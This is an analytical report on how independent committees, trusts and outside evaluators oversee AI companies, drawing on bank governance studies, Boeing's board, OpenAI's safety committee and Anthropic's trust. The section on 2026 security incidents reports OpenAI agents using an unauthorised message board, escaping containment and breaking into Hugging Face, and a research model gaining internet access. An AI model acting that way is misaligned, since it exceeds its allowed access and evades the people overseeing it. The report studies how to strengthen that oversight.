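An independent committee can be less effective at an AI company than at a bank and still make more difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that supervisors catch 80 per cent of a bank's serious mistakes and an independent risk committee catches half of the rest. The committee reduces the share of serious mistakes that nobody catches from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. Suppose also that an AI company's independent committee catches only a quarter of serious mistakes, but nobody else is checking. It reduces the share from 100 per cent to 75 per cent. In this example, the AI company's committee would make less difference than the bank's only if it caught fewer than one serious mistake in ten. The bank would still be far safer, because its supervisors and committee together catch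 90 per cent of serious mistakes.

An AI company could copy the way Regulation YY gets information to a bank's risk committee, even though it can't create its own supervisor. The bank must appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and who sends the committee reports at least every quarter. The officer's pay must not discourage an objective assessment of the risks. If an AI company gave its head of safety the same position, she could send the committee a bad test result without going through the chief executive, and her pay would not include a launch bonus. She would still work for the chief executive, and Regulation YY does not require the risk committee's consent before the bank dismisses its chief risk officer. A safety committee could ask for its charter to require its consent before the head of safety is dismissed.

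## Do independent directors reduce dangerous risk-taking?

AI companies are too few and too young for anyone to test statistically whether independent directors make them safer. Researchers have studied the question mostly at banks, where they can compare hundreds of boards and see how each bank fared in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks with more independent directors did not clearly take less risk. Having the people who measure risk report directly to the board looks more promising, although the evidence is thin.

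### Independent boards in the financial crisis

In *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 large banks, insurers and brokerages in 30 countries. They compared the percentage of independent directors on each board in December 2006 with the performance of the firm's shares from January 2007 to September 2008. Shareholders lost more at firms with more independent boards, even after the researchers adjusted for each firm's size, debts, country and performance in 2006.

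One possible explanation is that independent directors, acting for shareholders, had pushed managers to take large risks. The researchers checked this with two measures of risk before the crisis: how much a firm's share price moved from week to week, and its estimated chance of defaulting within a year. Firms with more independent boards were neither clearly riskier nor clearly safer on either measure.

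These firms raised more money than the others during the crisis by selling new shares. Selling shares after the price has collapsed is expensive for existing shareholders, but the money makes the firm more likely to be able to repay its lenders. In the three days around the announcement of a sale, the firm's share price fell by an average of 2 per cent relative to the world market. The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of its debt against default fell by about $4,000. When the researchers excluded the 57 firms that had raised money this way, they no longer found a clear link between independent boards and losses.

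The independent directors seem to have protected lenders at the shareholders' expense, much as a safety committee protects the public at the shareholders' expense when it delays a model. This result may therefore be some of the best evidence in favour of independent directors, even though it looks bad for them. But a bank whose capital fell too low risked intervention by its regulator, and the directors may have worried more about that than about the lenders. They also acted after the losses had begun, and an AI company may not get a similar warning.

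The study's main weakness is that Erkens and colleagues counted every non-executive director as independent, even one whose law firm worked for the bank. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, a study of 372 American banks, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) counted directors as independent only if they had no tie to the bank except their board seat. Banks with more of these directors still tended to have worse returns from July 2007 to December 2008, though the link was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

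Other studies had different results. Aebi and colleagues cite one by Cornett and others in which American banks with more independent boards did better in the crisis. A global study, *Corporate governance, blockholders, and financial distress*, suggests that a larger and more independent board could reduce financial distress during the crisis. But it found that independent boards increased distress in emerging markets, possibly because some directors were political appointees, who can be independent of management but still owe their jobs to someone else.

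### Boards and chief executives who served shareholders

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, asked why some large banks lost so much more than others between July 2007 and December 2008. They used a commercial index of features investors usually consider good governance to measure how "shareholder-friendly" each board was. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards generally did worse.

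Beltratti and Stulz suggest that the usual ideas about good governance may be wrong, or that these banks may have taken risks that investors liked at the time but that later turned out badly. The second explanation fits their finding that the banks with the highest share returns in 2006 suffered the largest losses in the crisis. The published paper, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), adds that banks with shareholder-friendly boards had been no less risky before the crisis. In a later presentation, Stulz (2012) reported that they had been closer to default in 2006. The index combines many board features, so the study can't show how much independence contributed.

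Banks whose chief executives had more of their own money at stake did not do better in the credit crisis either. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's financial incentive to raise the share price went with returns 9.6 percentage points lower during the crisis, although executives with more to lose might be expected to be more careful.

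The chief executives didn't sell their shares before the crash, and they lost enormous sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives took risks they expected to benefit shareholders. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) describe the opposing view, that pay schemes led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. Aebi and colleagues cite some evidence for this view, a study that found the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had cashed out large amounts of pay and shares before their firms collapsed.

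On either view, owning shares did not make these people careful enough. That weakens the argument that a director with most of her wealth in one company will be cautious about disasters, but does not refute it. Few bankers expected the crisis, whereas a safety committee member may have a report that describes the danger. The study also covers executives, who may behave differently from outside directors with smaller holdings.

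### The risk officer's boss

Aebi and colleagues had more detailed information on 85 of the larger banks in their sample. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. During the crisis, the seven had significantly better share returns and profits than other banks, while the six had significantly worse returns. Having a risk committee made no measurable difference to returns, and neither did giving the risk officer a place among the top executives.

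The paper's explanation is that the chief executive's job conflicts with the risk officer's. The chief executive wants the bank to grow, and the risk officer wants to limit the risks it takes to grow. If the officer reports to the chief executive, the chief executive can settle the disagreement before any director hears about it. This is plausible, but seven banks are very few, and good luck at two or three of them could produce the same result. A bank that lets its risk officer bypass the chief executive is also probably cautious in other ways.

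Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) give broader support to the same idea. They scored the strength and independence of the risk departments at 74 large American bank groups. As Aebi and colleagues recount, groups with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that caused the crisis and had fewer bad loans. The published version, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, covers 1995 to 2010 and finds that a higher score was associated with lower "tail risk", the risk of extreme losses, in the following year.

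These results are more relevant to safety than most of the others, because tail risk and bad loans are closer measures of danger than ordinary share returns. The longer period also makes the results less likely to be a fluke of one crisis. But the study measured the strength of a department inside the bank, not the independence of directors, and managers who dislike risk may build stronger risk departments.

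### When the law required a committee

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 initially required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Some already had one and others had to create one. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared these two groups using data from 2005 to 2018. They also compared banks slightly above the threshold with banks slightly below it, which should otherwise be similar.

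*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports no evidence that the risk committees required by the Dodd-Frank Act changed how risky the banks were. The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis, which also covered the law's requirement for a chief risk officer. Risk fell significantly in 3 per cent of them, rose significantly in 14 per cent and did not change significantly in the rest.

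An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), did find that risk fell after the law passed. The committees don't seem to have caused the drop, since the law changed many other things and the economy was recovering. The overall drop is also open to dispute, because *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd Frank Act* (2023) found that complex banks affected by the law increased their credit risk.

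This is probably the best evidence on whether risk committees cause banks to take less risk, but it is weak evidence about independence, because the rule required only the chair to be independent. The paper also notes that a committee might give a cautious bank the confidence to sensibly take more risk, which would partly offset any reduction at other banks.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, reached the same conclusion about banks that the law forced to set up a risk committee. But banks that had already set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if its members had more expertise in risk. These banks had smaller extreme losses but larger everyday swings in their share price. Those with more experts on the committee had fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk they took.

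The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees in 2017. The chairs described questioning managers and speaking regularly to the chief risk officer, often by phone between meetings, which suggests they did more than approve what executives proposed. They also said their committees spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections. Committee chairs have a reason to present themselves as active, though the promise of anonymity may have made them more candid.

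A voluntary committee may work better because the directors who created it wanted to know about risks. But the same directors might have been just as careful without it, in which case copying the committee would achieve nothing.

### Audit committees and honest accounts

Audit committees offer a narrower test. A company that manipulates its accounts leaves traces in them, so researchers can look for the behaviour the committee is supposed to prevent.

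The best-known study of audit committee independence, published by the accounting researcher April Klein in 2002, examined the accounts of large American companies in 1992 and 1993. Klein looked for "abnormal accruals", the parts of reported profit that neither cash receipts nor normal business activity can explain. Companies whose audit committees had a majority of independent directors had fewer abnormal accruals than companies whose committees did not, and the difference was statistically significant. She found no clear further benefit from full independence.

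Congress required full independence anyway in the same year. In a 2005 review of the research, Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued that most studies did not support that choice and that the evidence for members' financial expertise was somewhat better. She was objecting to the requirement that every member be independent, and her argument does not show that a committee run by executives would do as well.

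Klein's data are old, and abnormal accruals are evidence of manipulation but not proof. Still, her result fits Erkens and colleagues' finding that banks with more independent boards reported larger write-downs (reductions in the stated value of their assets) during the crisis. Those banks may have owned worse assets, or they may have admitted their losses sooner. If independent directors make a company quicker to admit bad news, that would be valuable at an AI company even if they never stopped a release.

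### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

In some ways, Boeing resembles an AI company more than a bank does. Its products can kill people who had no say in its decisions, its engineers know far more than its directors, and it loses customers to a rival when it delays. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

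Boeing's board was independent by the usual standards. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, also chaired it, but he was its only executive. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim to proceed. According to the ruling, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the full board did not regularly discuss it, and no procedure required managers to report safety problems to the directors. After the first 737 MAX crash, the directors relied largely on what Muilenburg chose to tell them.

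The court had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, and the case never went to trial. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Even so, a rule about who sits on the board would not have prevented the kind of failure the ruling describes, because nearly all the directors were already outsiders and none of them had been assigned to ask about safety.

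Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash. Its first chair, Edmund Giambastiani, was a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines. John Richardson, another retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, joined later that year. Both men knew a great deal about operating dangerous machines safely, but not about building airliners. Giambastiani had also been on Boeing's board for about ten years, so he shared responsibility for the oversight he was helping to correct.

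In January 2024, more than four years later, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and had not put back the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers.

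One accident isn't enough to conclude that the safety committee failed. The committee may have prevented other failures that nobody will hear about, and a few directors can't inspect bolts. They could have asked how often workers removed parts without recording it, but whether they did isn't public. Boeing's example shows that a board can be almost entirely independent and still pay little attention to safety. We can't tell from one company how often that happens, or whether a board with more executives would have noticed the faulty design.

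### Independence and expertise

Independent directors may be more willing to object, but they often know less about the business than executives do, so they may be less able to see when they should. If a study finds no benefit from independence, it may be because these two effects cancel out.

However, more expertise isn't always safer. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from banking and insurance tended to do worse in the crisis. They also describe research by Minton and others finding that boards with more financial expertise took more risk, earned more before the crisis and lost more during it. A former banker may understand mortgage securities well enough to see how profitable they could be. Stulz and colleagues found a different kind of expertise helpful, which included experience on another company's risk committee. For an AI company, this suggests that someone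 who has spent years looking for faults in models may be a better choice than someone who has spent years building and selling them, although the two jobs overlap more in AI than in banking.

To stop a dangerous release, a director must both recognise the danger and be willing to vote against the release. Suppose, using invented figures, that an executive would recognise 90 per cent of dangerous test results but vote to stop the release in only 40 per cent of those cases. She would stop 36 per cent of dangerous releases. An outsider who recognised 40 per cent and voted to stop 90 per cent of those would also stop 36 per cent. If the outsider hired a good technical adviser and came to recognise 70 per cent, she would stop 63 per cent.

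The executive could match the independent director only by becoming much more willing to stop her own company's product, which is probably harder to arrange than giving the director an adviser. But much of this benefit could disappear if the company chooses that adviser or decides which results the adviser may see.

### Why the evidence is hard to interpret

Companies often appoint more independent directors after something has gone wrong. Someone comparing aircraft makers in 2020 would have found a new safety committee at the company whose aircraft had just crashed, and might have wrongly concluded that safety committees cause crashes. Most of the bank studies reduce this problem by measuring boards in 2006, before the crisis, but they don't eliminate it. A bank with complicated and risky operations may have recruited independent directors years earlier for that reason. Aebi and colleagues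 acknowledge that they had no reliable way to rule out such hidden causes.

Most of the studies also measure share returns, the money investors made or lost, which is the wrong measure of dangerous risk-taking. Share returns reflect harm to other people only if the company has to pay for it or loses business because of it. If an AI safety committee delayed a model for three months and prevented a disaster, a study of share returns might record only the lost sales. Studies of tail risk are better, but they still measure losses to shareholders, and no similar figure exists for the danger that an AI model poses to the public.

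### What might carry over to AI companies

The finding about risk officers seems the most likely to apply to AI companies, because it depends on who hears bad news first, which matters in any company where the chief executive wants growth. The evidence for it is weak, but a company could give its head of safety a direct line to the committee at almost no cost, and reverse the change if it did not work.

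The results on chief executives' shareholdings probably apply in part to outside directors. They give good reason to doubt that a large personal stake makes someone careful about rare disasters, but don't show that a modest holding would distort an outside director's vote.

Independent bank directors' willingness to raise capital is much less likely to carry over to AI companies. Bank directors had to worry about regulators, but an AI company's directors would often have to choose caution without being forced to. None of these studies shows that independent directors do that.

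The disappointing results for compulsory risk committees suggest that a committee an AI company creates mainly to satisfy critics may not work well either. But none of the studies tested a committee that could hold back a particular product. That power could make a committee more effective, or it could make executives more careful about what they let it see.

AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence. OpenAI's committee had formally asked for two delays by the time its chair testified, which is too few for statistical analysis. But the company could publish what worried the committee in each case, what the extra testing found and whether engineers changed the model as a result. If either delay uncovered a serious fault, outsiders would learn more from that than from a list of the committee's members.

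## How independent is OpenAI's committee now?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is now part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can stop a release. None of its known members works for OpenAI. But three of the five probably also sit on the company's board, so they would be overseeing a business they help direct.

### The agreements of October 2025

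OpenAI originally planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation. The attorneys general then promised not to object in return for a list of commitments, which California recorded in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025). *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists nearly the same commitments for Delaware.

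The committee oversees safety and security in the development and release of models. It can require fixes "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The company writes those thresholds, but if executives loosened them, the committee could still halt a release.

A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. California's attorney general receives a copy of the contract, but it isn't public. Not For Private Gain, the campaign that reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, points out that OpenAI has never explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". Outsiders therefore don't know whether the committee has to approve, for example, a risky test on a model OpenAI doesn't plan to release.

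The company's directors and the committee's members must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, so a person who sits on both boards has the same duty in both roles. That is probably the best answer to worries about overlapping boards, but the duty is hard to enforce when only the director knows why she voted as she did.

California can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco over the agreement, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. If the foundation tried to remove the committee's power to stop releases, he could cite OpenAI's promise that the committee "will continue to have" that power.

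### Which directors must be independent?

A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests are a problem. The audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees must consist entirely of independent directors. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that OpenAI had set up these committees.

Neither attorney general obtained a similar rule for the SSC. Its chair must be a foundation director who is not on the company's board, but the published terms don't restrict who the other members can be. American bank rules similarly require only the chair of a risk committee to be independent. Under the published terms, the foundation could put Sam Altman back on the committee as an ordinary member. The foundation board's September 2024 resolution, which defines the committee's authority, might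 prevent this, but Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish it two years later.

The safety committee can stop Altman's products. OpenAI has shown no sign of wanting him back on it, but the published terms do less to keep him off it than off the committee that sets executives' pay.

### Who is on it

When OpenAI removed Altman from the committee in September 2024, it named four members. The foundation added Paul Christiano in September 2026, but its announcement mentioned only him and the chair, Zico Kolter. The table includes the other three members from 2024 on the assumption that they still serve, which seems likely.

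| Member | On the committee since | Role on the company's board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | Observer |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Director |

*Not For Private Gain*, written shortly before Christiano's appointment, found that Kolter was the only foundation director who was not also a director of the company. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano can stop a release only if at least one of the three company directors on the committee votes with them.

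### Christiano's appointment

The attorneys general wanted someone besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board. Delaware's terms required at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain complained that ten months had passed without a second foundation-only director. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI added in July, had joined both boards. Christiano became the second foundation-only director on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline.

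California's terms differ by one word, "current". They call for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. On a strict reading, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, so one of the existing directors would have had to leave the company's board. That would have reduced the overlap between the boards more than adding a newcomer did. But the word may only mean someone serving at the deadline, and even Not For Private Gain doesn't insist on the stricter reading.

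Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer for the foundation that controls the company, and he owes a fiduciary duty to the foundation's mission. If he hears in January that the company has promised a customer a new model for March, he can ask to see the safety tests in February. Microsoft's representative once had the same title, but an investor's observer gathers information for someone who may want a quick launch, and she probably owes the company nothing beyond her contract.

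Unlike an investor's observer, he can also vote on the committee to stop a release and on the foundation's board to replace the company's directors. Staying off the company's board may even help him, because he won't have to judge the safety of a launch plan he approved there.

Christiano's access is less certain than Kolter's. The agreements entitle Kolter, as the committee's chair, to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive everything directors regularly receive plus any other safety information they get. They give a second observer no similar rights, and the OpenAI Foundation did not say what Christiano would receive.

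### His government job

Christiano kept his US government post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department where he has worked on testing frontier models. According to a footnote in the foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself at CAISI from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Without the recusal, he could have tested OpenAI's models and its competitors' for the government while overseeing OpenAI. The recusal addresses both conflicts of interest, though the government loses an experienced evaluator on the work he knows best.

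He may still remember confidential facts about competitors' models from earlier evaluations. A general standard for testing AI could also help or hurt OpenAI without being obviously "related to OpenAI", so he and his managers will have to decide which matters count.

The footnote covers only his government work. Suppose an agency urgently wanted a new OpenAI model for military use and the committee was considering a two-month delay. Christiano would be voting on whether to delay something his employer wanted. This is plausible because OpenAI already has a contract with the Pentagon, although nothing suggests that anyone has pressured him in this way. He could recuse himself from that vote as well, but the committee would then lose the member who has probably spent the most time on the question.

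He may also have a financial tie to OpenAI, where he worked until 2021. The announcement does not say whether he owns OpenAI shares. If he does, he has the same financial interest in a release as any other shareholder.

### Two boards with mostly the same directors

The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. This power would be a strong threat if the boards were separate, but all except two of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the company stalled for three weeks on the committee's request for test results, the foundation's last resort would be a vote in which those directors decided whether to dismiss themselves.

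Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach directors when to set the company's interests aside. Not For Private Gain asked whether the foundation's board has its own lawyers, which would matter more if the foundation and the company disagreed.

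Shared directors also have advantages, because they routinely see the company's budget, contracts and product plans and can raise safety concerns at the meetings where the company makes its decisions. A completely separate foundation might learn of a product only after the company had sold it to customers. Two observers can supply some of this information, but they can't vote against a bad plan at the company's board meetings.

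The foundation may also see itself mainly as a charity that gives money away. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". The campaign Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the foundation's duty to oversee safety. It may be reading too much into his testimony, because Taylor was answering a question about whether the foundation employed safety researchers.

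But the foundation could easily get more help. Under California's terms, the company must give the foundation, for free, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could ask for five engineers to check the company's test results, and the company would have little ground to refuse. But the engineers would still be company employees, so the committee would need a say over their pay and promotion.

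Not For Private Gain also argues that most directors on both boards have business ties that could affect their judgment. Vélez runs Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, and Vince runs BNY, an American bank. OpenAI features both banks as customers on its website. It is hard to say which way these ties would influence a safety decision. A bank that uses OpenAI's models may want the next one released soon, but it is also an obvious target for anyone who uses a powerful model to break into computers.

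### Did Altman choose his overseers?

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, objects that Altman selected the current directors. A director with no OpenAI job, shares or contract could still feel that she owed her seat to Altman, whom she is supposed to oversee.

The history partly supports Fried. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and kept his seat. He and Altman are the only current directors who were on the board at the time. Altman discussed possible replacements with Microsoft's executives that month, which shows that he had influence over the choice, but not that he made it.

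Christiano does not fit Fried's argument well. On the day he joined, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge all AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. A chief executive who wanted obedient overseers would be unlikely to start with him, but might accept one outspoken critic on a large board for the sake of its reputation.

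The foundation replies that people who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger, and it calls Christiano "an independent voice". Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took these risks, though this was a first impression, since he had only just met them in that role.

Letting only independent directors choose new directors would address Fried's concern better than any single appointment. The attorneys general required the company to have a nominating committee with no executives on it, but only the foundation can appoint the company's directors. The foundation's board, where Altman has a vote, therefore needs such a committee most.

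### The security incidents of 2026

OpenAI's AI agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board since 12 May when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only about a week later, when Hugging Face made the attack public. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

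More independent members might not have helped in May. If OpenAI's own staff didn't understand what the agents were doing, they could not have explained it to a committee. But the warning signs in late June and early July were clearer. If OpenAI had been required to report such events to the committee's chair within a day, Kolter would have had at least two chances to ask why the tests were continuing.

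The break-in also happened before any release, and a release is the only thing the agreements explicitly allow the committee to halt. They do mention model development, so the committee could probably have demanded better isolation for the tests. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, which is useful, though the committee may then have to judge its own earlier oversight.

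OpenAI paused training twice in the following months. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had suspended its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

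It is unclear whether the committee asked for either pause, approved it or was only told about it. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, suggests that executives made the decisions. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". This version of the framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain notes that it leaves out the committee's power to stop a release.

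The release of Astra may be a better test. OpenAI released the model in early September, after warning in August about its cyber capabilities. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reported that the committee has the final say on such releases. If so, its members presumably approved Astra within about three weeks of the warning. New safeguards may have justified that. But Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach to safety.

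Kolter may have good reason to keep quiet, because executives might tell him less if they expected to read it in the news. But outsiders can't tell whether the committee questioned the company for days before approving Astra or approved it in ten minutes.

### The dismissed employees' letter

In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, during the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Mikita Balesni had tested models for misaligned behaviour. The three believe that staff are now afraid to speak. If they are right, that is a serious problem for the committee, because its part-time directors rely on employees like these to learn what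 is going wrong.

The letter doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, but in it the three respond to several accusations that were circulating. They deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, about a new kind of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They say Balesni had talked to directors and senior executives about his outside contacts. They write that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email because she still had access to an executive's inbox, and that she had asked for the access to end and reported the mistake within minutes. They also mention rumours about a "shared board-level memo", which they say nobody had raised with them.

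OpenAI may have a good case for the dismissals. A company investigating a break-in has to control what its staff tell outsiders, and if OpenAI's executives sincerely believed that these three had passed on confidential material, they had an ordinary reason to dismiss them. The employees write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, so the two sides may disagree in good faith about what the rules allowed.

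The committee could help settle this by reading the company's evidence, interviewing the three without executives present, and asking the remaining safety staff whether they would still report an alarming result. It is unclear whether it has done so. The agreements don't mention the dismissal of safety staff, and whether such a dismissal counts as an action "relating to safety and security" may depend on the unpublished contract.

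Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators, to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with other safety organisations. Clear rules would be a small burden on OpenAI and would also help the committee, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to say often say nothing.

### Can outside assessors reach the committee?

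At least one group of outside assessors can take its concerns directly to the committee. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work inside the company.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company and can then appeal to executives and the committee. If that doesn't work, it can raise the matter with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. OpenAI's announcement has a section on programme-wide oversight and dispute resolution, so the other three may have a similar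 route.

The unredacted report is especially important because Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model had deceived its testers, the committee would be the only body outside OpenAI's management certain to hear about it, and the public would have to trust the committee to act.

OpenAI still controls what Transluce can find. It approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and limits the first pilot to six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, which removes one reason to please the company. But it hopes to carry out a longer assessment in 2027, which requires OpenAI's agreement.

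Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. But the team's contact with employees is restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if employees who are not on an approved list approach the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who was not on the list and was afraid of her managers could not quietly use Apollo to get a message to the committee.

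Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages.

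OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Transluce plans to report which requests for access OpenAI granted and which it refused. If Transluce appeals a refusal to the committee, outsiders may see for the first time whether the committee overruled the company.

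## Can an outside trust keep Anthropic's board independent of founders and investors?

OpenAI gave a committee the power to halt a release, while Anthropic relies more on who appoints its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of up to five people who own no shares in the company, can fill four of the seven board seats. The founders decide who fills the other three, and outside investors have had almost no say in this since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. The founders can apparently also overrule the trust if employees side with them. The trust therefore protects the board from investors better than from the founders.

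### How the trust works

The directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic may weigh the public's interests against profit. But normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and Anthropic argued in 2023 that this pushes directors to put stockholders' returns first. It therefore created a stockholder with no interest in returns by issuing the trust a special class of shares, Class T, which pay nothing but let it elect and remove some of the directors. Outside lawyers who helped design the trust described the founders' motives in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, and thought that laws and norms did not yet limit AI companies as they limit other powerful industries.

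The LTBT is legally a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. This means no beneficiary can sue a trustee who neglects the job, as one could in an ordinary trust. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. If the trustees became too friendly with the founders, the founders' own company and its owners would have the clearest right to sue them.

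Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected new trustees by majority vote to one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that they must tell the board's nominating and governance committee about an appointment in advance. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, a co-founder, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. She could object to a candidate before the trustees make the appointment, though the notice requirement doesn't give her a veto.

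Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. It did not disclose their pay in its 2023 announcement. Even a generous fee would affect a trustee's independence less than an ordinary director's, because a trustee who annoys the company needs only her fellow trustees' votes to stay.

A trustee might still hope for a job at the company. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left seven months later to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee. But the independence rules for banks and listed companies would not have prevented the move, because they cover a director's past jobs,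 not future ones. A two-year ban on working for Anthropic after leaving the trust would be simple to write and would probably deter few good candidates.

Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about the risks of AI. The company's policies largely determine what trustees learn before a release. Under the 2025 version of its main safety policy, the chief executive and a senior safety official decided whether to release a more dangerous model, then had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead. The trustees could object before the release, but the company did not need their consent.

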